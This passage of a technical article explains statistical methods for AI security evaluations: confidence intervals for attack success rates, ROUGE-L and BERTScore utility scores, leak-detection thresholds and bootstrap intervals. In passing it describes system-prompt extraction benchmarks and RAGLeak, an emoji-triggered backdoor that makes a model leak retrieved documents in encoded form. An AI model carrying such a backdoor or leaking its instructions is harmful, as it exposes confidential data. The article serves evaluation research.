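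The simulation's design partly guarantees the good result for the uniform prior. When the true rates are drawn from the prior, a 95% Bayesian interval must cover them 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals failed mildly, becoming too wide in small samples but less so as n grew. The researchers also tested three fixed rates, 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each.

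For security evaluations, the main gap in this design is that it tests few extreme rates. A good defence should keep the ASR below 5%, but only about a tenth of uniformly drawn rates are below 5% or above 95%. The most extreme fixed rate is 95%, which is equivalent to 5% with success and failure exchanged. The 92.5% figure therefore mostly reflects rates for which the Wald interval works fairly well.

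*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested extreme rates more thoroughly. It introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. Its simulations for binary results used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0 or 100%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. The percentile bootstrap interval covered the true rate 69.4% of the time with 15 trials and 91.4% with 100. The Wald interval performed almost identically, at 69.1% and 91.3%, while the Wilson interval covered the true rate 95.6% and 94.6% of the time.

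The paper also drew small samples from the results of real benchmarks and treated the success rate on the full benchmark as the truth.

| Method | Average coverage, simulated | Worst coverage, simulated | Average width, simulated | Average coverage, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
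| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 95.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |

The 16.6% is close to what the binomial formula predicts. At a true rate of 2%, ten trials produce no successes 82% of the time. For each of those samples, the bootstrap interval contains only zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 18%. Four more elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not solve the problem. Their average coverage ranged from 74.5% to 84.9%, and each had a worst case of 16.6% or lower.

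On the real benchmarks the bootstrap did much better, with coverage of 85.5% for samples of 15 and 95.3% for samples of 100. This is probably because most of these benchmarks measure general abilities, for which success rates near 0 or 100% are less common. Attack success rates against a strong defence are closer to the extreme simulated cases, so the 95.3% coverage is weak evidence that the bootstrap would be reliable there. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 trials and recommends Wilson for binary results.

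### The dispute over "exact"

Statisticians broadly agree that the Wald interval is poor, but not on what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice, citing Agresti and Coull's 1998 paper "Approximate is better than 'exact' for interval estimation of binomial proportions". In 2001, Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples but preferred the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. This method adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures, then applies the Wald formula. The resulting interval has the same centre as Wilson's but is wider, and its upper limit is 8.5% for 0 successes in 50 attempts.

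Their case rests on average performance. Across many different rates, Clopper–Pearson's average coverage is closer to 98% than 95%, so its intervals are wider than necessary. In Arawjo's simulations they were about 10% wider than Wilson's. Because width shrinks with the square root of n, Clopper–Pearson would need roughly a fifth more trials to match Wilson's width. Wilson's coverage, however, is slightly below 95% for some true rates and slightly above it for others.

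The case for Clopper–Pearson starts from Neyman's definition, which requires 95% coverage whatever the true value is. An evaluation has one true rate, and good coverage at other rates doesn't help if coverage at that rate is poor. Evaluators don't know the true rate, so they can't tell whether coverage is poor there.

The Wilson interval's coverage dips sharply when the true rate is very close to zero. One success in 100 trials gives an interval that starts at 0.18%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval covers it only when no attack succeeds, which happens in 84% of evaluations. Larger samples move the dip closer to zero without making it shallower. Arawjo's lowest simulated rate, 2%, is too high to show this dip, so the table's minimum coverage of 90.8% overstates Wilson's worst case.

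In these misses, the whole interval lies above the true rate, so the evaluator overestimates how often the attack works. This is the safer error when judging whether a defence is good enough. Wilson's upper limits are much more accurate than its lower limits. At 10 successes in 100, the upper limit is 17.44%. If that were the true rate, 10 or fewer successes would occur in 2.8% of evaluations, close to the target of 2.5%. The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson therefore matters little for a claim that a low attack rate stays below some limit.

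The same dip in coverage occurs near 100%, so it matters more for an attack that almost always works. If 99 of 100 attacks succeed, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 99.82%. If the true rate is slightly higher than that, the whole interval falls below it in 16% of evaluations, and the evaluator underestimates the attack.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than the Wilson interval, but Wilson's is wider when every attack fails in a test of at least 46 trials. Both intervals then start at 0, so the upper limit determines the width. With no successes in 100 trials, that limit is 3.62% for Clopper–Pearson and 3.70% for Wilson. For large n, the limits approach 3.69/n and 3.84/n respectively. With one success in 100 trials, Clopper–Pearson is again wider, at 5.4 percentage points compared with 5.3 for Wilson. An evaluator who reports zero successes in a large test therefore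 won't get a narrower interval by switching to Wilson, although the difference is too small to affect any decision.

Related trials or judge errors can also reduce coverage more than the choice between the two methods would. This weakens the argument for insisting on exactness, but it isn't a reason to choose a narrower interval.

### Choosing a method

Clopper–Pearson is the best default when a safety claim depends on one interval, particularly when few or no attacks succeed. It gives the strongest coverage guarantee, and at such low counts its interval is hardly wider than Wilson's. Wilson suits a large table of rates where readers want a fair impression of the uncertainty and no single limit is decisive. Either method is defensible for an ordinary ASR, such as 20% or 60%.

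A Bayesian interval suits an evaluator who wants a probability statement about the true rate and is willing to defend a prior. The uniform prior gives sensible upper limits when successes are rare. The Jeffreys prior performs well on average, but its upper limit after zero successes is too low for a cautious security claim. The Wald interval nearly matches the others when successes and failures are both plentiful, but there is little reason to use it even then, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

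The ordinary bootstrap has no advantage for independent successes and failures. Resampling whole cases is useful when attacks are related, but both methods return an interval of zero width if no attack succeeds.

As with one-sided and two-sided limits, evaluators should choose the method before they see the counts. Otherwise, after 50 failed attacks, they could report an upper limit of 4.88% or 7.13% depending on which method in the table they picked, and the lower limit would not be evidence of a stronger defence.

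## ROUGE-L and BERTScore as measures of utility

The intervals so far are all calculated from a count of successes. ROUGE-L and BERTScore instead give each summary a similarity score, which allows for summaries that are partly right. The mean of these scores needs a different interval, even though it usually lies between 0 and 1 like a success rate.

### ROUGE-L

The computer scientist Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE-L in 2004 as one of several scores for automatic summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Unnecessary words lower the precision and missing words lower the recall. The F-score, or F1, combines the two:

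F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "the meeting moved to Friday at noon" and the answer is "the meeting is on Friday". The longest common subsequence is "the", "meeting", "Friday". Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/7 and F1 is 0.5.

For longer texts, a program builds up the LCS one word at a time. If the current words in the two texts match, the LCS is one word longer than it was without them. If they don't match, the program tries leaving out each word in turn and keeps the longer LCS.

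```python
def lcs(a, b):
    row = [0] * (len(b) + 1)
    for x in a:
        diagonal = 0
        for j, y in enumerate(b, 1):
            above = row[j]
            row[j] = diagonal + 1 if x == y else max(above, row[j - 1])
            diagonal = above
    return row[-1]

ref = "the meeting moved to Friday at noon".split()
ans = "the meeting is on Friday".split()
f1 = 2 * lcs(ref, ans) / (len(ref) + len(ans))   # 0.5
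```

The next table compares this answer with two others.

| Answer | LCS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting is on Friday | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| the meeting moved to Monday at noon | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| it is now on Friday at midday | 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The second answer has the highest score even though it is false, and the third has the lowest even though it gives the right day and time. ROUGE-L gives "Friday" no more weight than "the", so one wrong word lowers the score only slightly, even when it makes the answer false.

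For the same reason, some successful attacks barely lower ROUGE-L. Suppose a 60-word summary shares 30 words, in order, with a 60-word reference, which gives an F1 of 0.50. If an injection makes the assistant add a six-word sentence with the attacker's link, F1 falls only to 0.48. A utility score measured under attack therefore can't replace the ASR.

ROUGE-L also has settings that change the score. Some programs reduce words to their stems first, so that "meetings" matches "meeting", and some compare long texts sentence by sentence. Evaluators should report these settings and say whether the score is recall or F1.

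### BERTScore

BERTScore gives credit for similar meaning as well as identical words. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this is useful with the reference "people like foreign cars". Two older overlap metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which is a much better paraphrase. ROUGE-L does too, with F1 scores of 0.44 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

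BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

The next step compares every token in the reference with every token in the answer. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

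cosine similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Suppose the reference is "meeting cancelled" and the answer is "session called off". With invented but plausible similarities, the comparison might look like this:

| | session | called | off |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| cancelled | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. The matching is greedy, so several tokens can share the same match. For example, "called" and "off" can both match "cancelled".

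Recall is the average of the best matches for the reference tokens, (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75. Precision is the same average for the answer tokens, (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.65)/3 = 0.72. F1, computed as before, is 0.73, whereas ROUGE-L would be zero because the texts share no words.

BERTScore can optionally give rare tokens more weight. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. With 100 references, a token that appears in only one has a weight of 4.6, a token in half of them 0.7, and a token in all of them zero (before a small adjustment for unknown tokens). Recall is then the weighted average of the best matches, and precision works the same way. The weights are the same for every system scored on one test set but differ between test sets.

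Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of machine translation systems. Weighting raised the correlation between F1 and the human ratings from 0.50 to 0.83 for translation from Turkish to English, but hardly changed it for the other six languages translated into English. The Turkish figure comes from only five systems, so it is weak evidence for weighting in general. Hugging Face also cautions in its documentation that BERTScore's agreement with human judgement depends on the model and the language pair.

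### Raw and rescaled BERTScore

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores occupy a small part of that range. With RoBERTa models the range is "exceedingly small", according to the software's release notes as reproduced by the package-tracking site PyUp. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry the model learns may be responsible. If most of its vectors point in broadly similar directions, even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Greedy matching raises scores further by keeping only the best match for each token, and averaging over a whole text evens out the remaining differences.

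To make the scores easier to read, the researchers introduced a baseline b. They paired random sentences from web pages, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average BERTScore of these unrelated pairs. The rescaled score is:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

A text that resembles the reference no more than a random sentence does now scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1.

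*PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the PyPI page for the researchers' software, gives an example in which the same files score 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled. These scores imply that unrelated text has a baseline score of about 0.83, which is 0.17 below a perfect match on the raw scale. Rescaling therefore multiplies every difference by about six, including the width of a confidence interval, so ±0.005 in raw scores becomes ±0.03.

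Rescaling BERTScore doesn't change the strength of the evidence for a difference between two defences, because the difference and its standard error grow by the same factor. But a reader who doesn't know the scale can't tell whether a loss of 0.02 is negligible or substantial. Changing the model, or the layer that supplies the vectors, also changes the baseline and spread of the scores. An interval for a mean BERTScore therefore means little unless the evaluator states the model, layer and rescaling. Evaluators can do this by copying into the paper the code that the software prints, such as `roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0`, which stands for layer 17 of RoBERTa-large without rare-word weighting.

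In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used BERTScore to check whether a hidden backdoor damages a language model's ordinary work. In their main tests, the score changed by at most 0.02 on medical questions and 0.01 on questions about company emails. Their description of the metric omits the model, layer and rescaling, which readers need to interpret these changes. If these were raw scores from RoBERTa-large, a loss of 0.02 would be 0.12 after rescaling. The medical scores are probably not raw RoBERTa-large scores, because one undamaged model scored only 0.63, far below RoBERTa-large's average for random sentences.

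### Similarity and correctness

BERTScore would probably also give a high score to the false answer about Monday. Weekday names occur in similar contexts, so they tend to have similar vectors, and the other six words match almost perfectly.

*Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (Mu, 2022) describes programs that turn each input text into a string that isn't a summary but is likely to score well. On representative metrics, these strings matched or beat the best summarisation systems of the time, so a high score doesn't prove that a summary is good. Failures this extreme are unlikely in a security evaluation, because an ordinary defence isn't designed to exploit the metric.

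Low scores are also ambiguous, because a document has many good summaries and the reference is only one of them. A defence that makes the assistant write shorter summaries or use different words can lower the score without making the summaries worse. Similarity scores are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same documents than for judging one version alone. Even then, someone should read a sample of the summaries whose scores changed most. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the mean score, and a larger test set doesn't make the score a better measure of correctness.

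### Why a mean score is not a binomial proportion

A mean ROUGE-L of 0.45 over 100 summaries is an average of partial scores, most of which may be between 0.3 and 0.6, rather than a count of 45 successes. The binomial formula assumes that every score is 0 or 1, which is the most spread-out set of scores that can have a given mean.

The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, so the mean of the squared scores is at most the mean score, p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus p², so it is at most p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance reaches this maximum only if every score is 0 or 1.

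Suppose the summaries' scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 summaries, the standard error is 0.15/√100 = 0.015, and a normal 95% interval is about ±0.03. A binomial interval for 45 successes in 100 is about ±0.10, more than three times as wide. An evaluator who used the binomial interval would need about 11 times as many summaries to get an interval as narrow as the normal one.

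The extra width can lead an evaluator to dismiss real damage as chance. If a second defence, tested on another 100 summaries, lowers the mean from 0.45 to 0.39 with the same spread, the loss is 2.8 times its true standard error, but only 0.9 times the standard error calculated with the binomial formula.

Treating each word as a trial makes the confidence interval too narrow. A hundred 60-word summaries contain 6,000 words, and a binomial interval for 6,000 trials would be about ±0.013, less than half the correct width. The words in one summary aren't independent, because a model that misreads a document gets many of them wrong together.

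A valid method gives equivalent intervals for raw and rescaled BERTScores, but the binomial formula does not. For a raw mean of 0.90 over 100 texts, it gives ±0.059. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 turns the mean into about 0.41, for which the formula gives ±0.096, or only ±0.016 when converted back to the raw scale.

A few blocked documents can widen the correct interval. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of the 100 documents, which then score zero, while the other 90 average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The overall mean is again 0.45, but the standard deviation is now 0.21 and the interval is about ±0.04. The evaluator should then also report the share of blocked documents. That share is a true proportion, so a Clopper–Pearson interval suits it, as it does the task-completion rates in *Meta-SecAlign*. For the mean score, the evaluator can use the normal interval or resample the individual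 scores.

### Similarity thresholds for leaks

Some evaluations turn a similarity score into a yes-or-no result. This is common for attacks that try to make a model reveal confidential text, because a response may contain all of the text, part of it or none. The evaluator chooses a threshold and counts any response above it as a successful leak.

*Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for attacks that extract system prompts, includes the system prompts of 197 customised versions of ChatGPT. A system prompt contains the developer's instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. An attack succeeds if the ROUGE-L recall between the system prompt and the model's response is above 0.8.

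Recall is the right choice here because an attacker doesn't mind extra text. If a 400-word response contains a 100-word system prompt in full, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.4.

For one attack on one model, the result is k leaks out of 197 prompts, and a binomial interval applies. It extends at most about 7 percentage points either way. The interval doesn't apply to the benchmark's average susceptibility score, which averages the success rates of the most successful attack in each category.

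Changing the threshold can shift the rate by more than this sampling error. In an invented example, 200 attacks produce 60 responses with a recall above 0.9, 20 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 50 between 0.5 and 0.8.

| Recall threshold | Leaks | ASR | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 0.8 | 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| 0.5 | 130 of 200 | 65% | 58% to 72% |

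Each interval is correct for its own definition of a leak, but none includes the uncertainty about which definition is best. More trials would narrow all three intervals but would not bring the rates closer together.

Published thresholds differ just as much. *PSM* (2025), which describes a defence for system prompts, counts a leak if ROUGE-L recall exceeds 0.9 or if a language model judges the response to be a paraphrase of the prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a cosine similarity above 0.9, on the grounds that earlier work had found similarities above 0.9 in most cases. This is a weak reason, because a threshold that most cases pass doesn't necessarily separate leaks from harmless responses.

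The choice of threshold matters more when many scores lie near it. If a model either repeated a confidential text in full or refused outright, few scores would fall in between, and moving the threshold would hardly change the rate. Evaluators can check this by recalculating the rate at several thresholds. *LeakDojo* (2026) tests attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves relevant documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. It counts a leak when ROUGE-L recall exceeds 0.5 for any retrieved passage. The researchers took this value from earlier work and tried a range of thresholds to justify it.

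Changing the threshold can also change scores without changing the conclusions. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of information extraction rather than security, raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowered one model's score for finding overlapping information from 61.1 to 56.1, but the ranking of the two models stayed the same in every category.

In *RAGLeak*, Chen and colleagues test a backdoor that makes a model reveal retrieved documents in encoded form when the user's question contains a certain emoji. They count a leak when ROUGE-L between the text the attacker decodes and the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5. With 2,000 test cases per dataset, the sampling error in the leak rate is at most about 2 percentage points either way.

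On a dataset of computer code, however, the three main models had an "attack success rate" of 40% to 44% with no backdoor and no attack. On the medical and email data, the rate was 0% or 1%. According to the paper, programs with similar purposes share syntax and structure, so a normal answer often resembles the retrieved code. A narrow confidence interval around 44% would be a precise estimate of this resemblance but would give little information about leaks.

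The backdoor raised the rate on code to between 86% and 88%, so it clearly revealed more. But an older backdoor that paraphrases the documents had a rate of only 11% on one model, compared with 44% for the same model without an attack. Since that backdoor was designed to leak the documents, it can hardly have revealed less than the unattacked model did. The threshold evidently measures copied wording, which a paraphrase avoids.

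One of the defences tested in *RAGLeak* blocks any output whose ROUGE-L similarity to the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5. It reduced the ASR of all the older attacks to zero. The definitions almost guarantee this result, because those attacks leak text directly and the filter blocks the outputs that would count as successes. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 0 successes in 2,000 trials is 0.18%, but citing it as evidence of security would be misleading, since a paraphrase just below the threshold could still reveal a secret.

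*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025), which studies the extraction of private training data, found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore could give conflicting results for the same text. It preferred ROUGE-L for details such as email addresses and phone numbers, where a similar but different string is useless to an attacker.

Evaluators can check a ROUGE-L threshold against human judgement. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) used ROUGE-L to decide whether answers to questions were correct. The researchers labelled by hand 200 answers that scored between 0 and 1, since scores of exactly 0 or 1 were rarely in doubt. Higher thresholds rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the correct ones. The researchers chose 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which rejected at least 90% of the wrong answers, and reported results for all three.

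The same approach would work for leaks. An evaluator can fix the main threshold before the test, have people read a sample of responses that score above and below it, and report the leak rate at several thresholds, each with its own binomial interval.

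## Bootstrap intervals for mean ROUGE-L and BERTScore

The bootstrap estimates how much a mean score would vary between test sets by drawing new test sets from the collected scores. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979. It needs no formula for the distribution of the scores, so it suits ROUGE-L and BERTScore, whose distributions vary across systems and datasets. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson interval, it does not guarantee its stated coverage for a finite number of tasks, and with few tasks its intervals are usually too narrow.

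### The percentile bootstrap

The evaluator first records one score for each of n benign tasks. The simplest version of the bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps B times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B means as the limits of the 95% interval.

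Ideally, the evaluator would draw many new test sets from the population, but only one is available. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes the solution as a plug-in principle, in which an estimate is substituted for whatever is unknown. The usual standard error substitutes only the sample standard deviation, while the bootstrap substitutes the whole set of observed scores for the population.

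Suppose an assistant receives ten documents, summarises nine and refuses to summarise the tenth. The refusal scores 0.05 on ROUGE-L, and the nine summaries score between 0.38 and 0.61.

```python
import numpy as np

scores = np.array([0.52, 0.47, 0.61, 0.38, 0.55,
                   0.44, 0.58, 0.49, 0.41, 0.05])
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
B = 10_000
resamples = rng.choice(scores, size=(B, len(scores)))  # with replacement
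means = resamples.mean(axis=1)
lower, upper = np.quantile(means, [0.025, 0.975])      # about 0.35 and 0.53
```

The mean is 0.45 and the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.53. Most of this width comes from the refusal. About 35% of resamples leave it out, and their means average 0.49. Another 39% include it once, with an average of 0.45, and the rest include it at least twice, with averages of 0.41 or lower.

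The resampled means centre on the observed mean, 0.45, not the unknown population mean. Resampling therefore can't correct for a test set that happens to be unrepresentative, and only estimates how far chance could have moved the result.

### More resamples or more tasks

Increasing the number of resamples, B, reduces the random variation from the simulation but not the uncertainty due to the sample size, n. In the example, the lower limit has a simulation error of about 0.011 with 200 resamples, 0.005 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 10,000. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* considers 1,000 enough for rough work and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. Resampling reuses stored scores without running the model again, so there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000.

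As B grows, the interval's limits stabilize, but its width doesn't approach zero. Only more tasks can make it substantially narrower. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect of adding test items, using summaries of news articles. They drew 1,000 resamples from the scores of 100 articles, and another 1,000 from the scores of the full test set of 11,490. With 115 times as many articles, the variance of the systems' mean ROUGE and BERTScore fell by about 99%, as expected, because the variance of a mean is proportional to 1/n. This made the intervals about a tenth as wide.

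### Why the interval is too short in small samples

The standard interval for a mean is the t-interval. With m for the mean score and s for the sample standard deviation, it is:

m ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because s is an estimate, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. For the ten scores, t is 2.26 and the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.56. The percentile interval is about a fifth narrower.

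The difference has two causes. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the whole population, so it divides the sum of their squared deviations from the mean by n, whereas s uses n − 1. This multiplies the standard error by √((n − 1)/n). The percentile interval also doesn't allow for the uncertainty in s, so its limits are about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors from the centre when the resampled means are roughly normal.

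With 15 tasks, the first factor is 0.966 and the second is 1.96/2.14, or 0.914. Their product is 0.883, so the percentile interval is about 12% narrower than the t-interval.

| Tasks | t multiplier | Percentile interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26 | 18% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 6% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 3% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2% |

If the scores followed a normal distribution, the t-interval would have exactly 95% coverage, and an interval 12% narrower would have about 92%.

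An evaluator who resamples separately within categories needs enough tasks in each one, because the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by a factor that depends on the size of each category, not on the total number of tasks. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives the example of a British government survey of welfare fraud that had only two people in each subgroup. Resampling within subgroups would have multiplied the standard error by √½, making it 29% too small, however many subgroups there were.

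### Skewed scores and two corrections

A few refusals among otherwise good summaries give the scores a long tail on the low side. Scores crowded just below the maximum of 1 have the same shape. Skewness measures this asymmetry as the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is −1.67 for the ten scores, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution.

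When scores are skewed, the sample mean and standard deviation are correlated. A test set that happens to contain no refusals has a high mean and a small standard deviation, so its interval is narrow and too high, and the true mean may be several standard errors below it. The t-interval does not correct for this correlation, and the percentile interval corrects for it only slightly.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same resampled means but reads off different percentiles. It calculates two adjustments. The first, z₀, depends on the share of resampled means below the observed mean. If the share is one half, z₀ is zero. The second, a, measures skew:

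z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled means below m)

a = Σ(xᵢ − m)³ / (6 × [Σ(xᵢ − m)²]^(3/2))

Here xᵢ is the score of task i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. In place of the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, BCa uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

with z = −1.96 for the lower limit and z = 1.96 for the upper. When z₀ and a are both zero, this gives back the usual percentiles. For the ten scores both are about −0.09, so BCa takes roughly the 0.5th and 93.5th percentiles. The whole interval moves down, to about 0.31 to 0.52.

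The bootstrap-t replaces Student's multiplier with one estimated from the data. For each resample, with mean m* and standard deviation s*, it calculates

t* = (m* − m)/(s*/√n)

The lower limit is m − t*₉₇.₅ × s/√n, where t*₉₇.₅ is the 97.5th percentile of t*. The upper limit uses the 2.5th percentile instead. Resamples without the refusal have a high mean and a small spread, so their t* is large. The 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles are about 3.8 and −1.5, compared with 2.26 and −2.26 for the t-interval.

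| Method | 95% interval for the ten scores | Width |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.18 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.26 to 0.52 | 0.26 |

With 100 scores distributed in the same way, all four intervals would run from about 0.42 to 0.48. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) cites a guideline that the t-interval needs (5.66 × skewness)² observations to reach 94% coverage. If the population were as skewed as the ten scores, the guideline would require about 90 tasks, three times the common rule of thumb of 30.

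In large samples, BCa and the bootstrap-t both give more accurate interval limits than the percentile method. Owen compared methods on small samples, of 2 to 20 observations, and found that BCa gives shorter intervals but often has coverage far below its stated level. The bootstrap-t has coverage much closer to that level, but its intervals are long and vary greatly in length.

The bootstrap-t can also fail when many scores are identical. Suppose 14 of 15 answers score a perfect 1 and the other scores 0.4. About 36% of resamples contain only perfect scores, so their standard deviation is zero and t* is infinite. The lower limit is then minus infinity. Owen instead gives every score a random positive weight in each resample, so the 0.4 is always included and the standard deviation stays above zero. In his tests, this method usually had better coverage than BCa and shorter intervals than the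 ordinary bootstrap-t.

### Coverage for continuous scores

Arawjo's simulations for the evalstats package also covered continuous scores between 0 and 1. They used 14 score distributions, including strongly skewed ones, one with 70% zeros and one with 70% perfect scores. The distribution with 70% zeros resembles the scores that an overcautious filter would produce by blocking most documents.

| Method | Coverage, n = 15 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Worst case | Average width |
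|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 37.4% | 0.127 |
| BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 34.5% | 0.130 |
| Bootstrap-t | 88.8% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 32.7% | 0.150 |
| t-interval | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% | 0.138 |
| Logit-t interval | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 0.144 |

The worst case is the lowest coverage for any one combination of distribution and sample size. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that intervals that assume no particular distribution typically have coverage below the stated level, which improves as n grows.

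At n = 15, the t-interval is wider than the percentile bootstrap interval, but its coverage is less than two percentage points higher. Most of the shortfall in coverage therefore comes from the shapes of the distributions, not from the 12% difference in width. The bootstrap-t does worse here than Owen's results would suggest. One possible reason is that several of Arawjo's distributions have many scores at 0 or 1, so resamples can lose nearly all their spread.

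BCa improves coverage by only about one percentage point, but other studies also found it better than the percentile bootstrap. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared the two methods on nine metrics for image segmentation, which measure how well a model's outline matches an expert's. BCa had significantly higher coverage for the mean of every metric at all nine sample sizes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the percentile bootstrap erratic and BCa better for success rates of 90% and 95%.

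The logit-t interval did best by a wide margin. It calculates a t-interval for the log-odds of the mean, ln(m/(1 − m)), and converts the limits back. In its usual form, the interval on the log-odds scale is:

ln(m/(1 − m)) ± t × (s/√n)/(m(1 − m))

For the ten scores, the logit-t interval is 0.34 to 0.56, the same as the t-interval. The two differ near the ends of the scale. If 15 tasks have a mean of 0.95 and a standard error of 0.03, the t-interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01, which includes impossible values above 1. The logit-t interval runs from 0.83 to 0.99. It extends further below the mean, where the sample could be missing low scores.

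The simulated distributions are harder for these intervals than most summarisation data. On Arawjo's samples from real benchmarks, which included ROUGE-L scores for two sets of news summaries, the percentile bootstrap interval covered the mean 91.6% of the time with 15 tasks, 94.5% with 50 and 96.4% with 100. The logit-t interval's coverage stayed between 95.7% and 97.0%. These figures are probably a better guide than the simulations for an ordinary summariser, but a defence that causes refusals would make its scores more like the simulated ones.

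For a mean ROUGE-L over fewer than 100 tasks, the logit-t interval is the best-supported choice. It doesn't suit rescaled BERTScore, which can be negative, so a t-interval or BCa interval is more practical for that metric. Both need more tasks if the scores are skewed. With several hundred tasks and no extreme skew, the methods give nearly the same interval. The bootstrap's main advantage is then that the same code works for a trimmed mean or any other summary of the scores that has no simple standard error.

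### Guarantees for scores between 0 and 1

Clopper–Pearson can guarantee its coverage because success counts follow the binomial distribution. Mean scores follow no single distribution across evaluations, so the bootstrap estimates their distribution from the observed scores and can't guarantee coverage.

Suppose the test set had contained only the nine ordinary documents. Their mean is 0.49, and the percentile interval runs from 0.45 to 0.54. If one in five documents in the population causes a refusal, the true mean is about 0.41, but a sample of nine will contain no refusals 13% of the time. Resampling can't produce a refusal that the test set doesn't include, so the percentile interval misses the true mean. The t-interval, from 0.43 to 0.55, misses it too.

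Owen cites a theorem from 1956 by Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage that rules out a useful guaranteed interval for the mean when the scores can take any value. An extremely rare but enormous score could move the mean as far as one likes without ever appearing in the sample. Scores between 0 and 1 avoid this problem, since an outcome with a probability of 1% can't move the mean by more than 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality uses this fact to give an interval with guaranteed coverage at every sample size, provided the tasks are independent draws from the population:

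m ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

With α = 0.05, the interval for the ten scores runs from 0.02 to 0.88, which is almost uninformative. The formula ignores the observed spread, so the interval must be wide enough for the most spread-out scores possible. Empirical Bernstein intervals use the observed spread but add a term for the uncertainty in it. The next table compares half-widths for scores with a standard deviation of 0.15, using a standard version of the Bernstein formula by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil.

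| Tasks | t-interval | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.030 | ±0.136 | ±0.148 |
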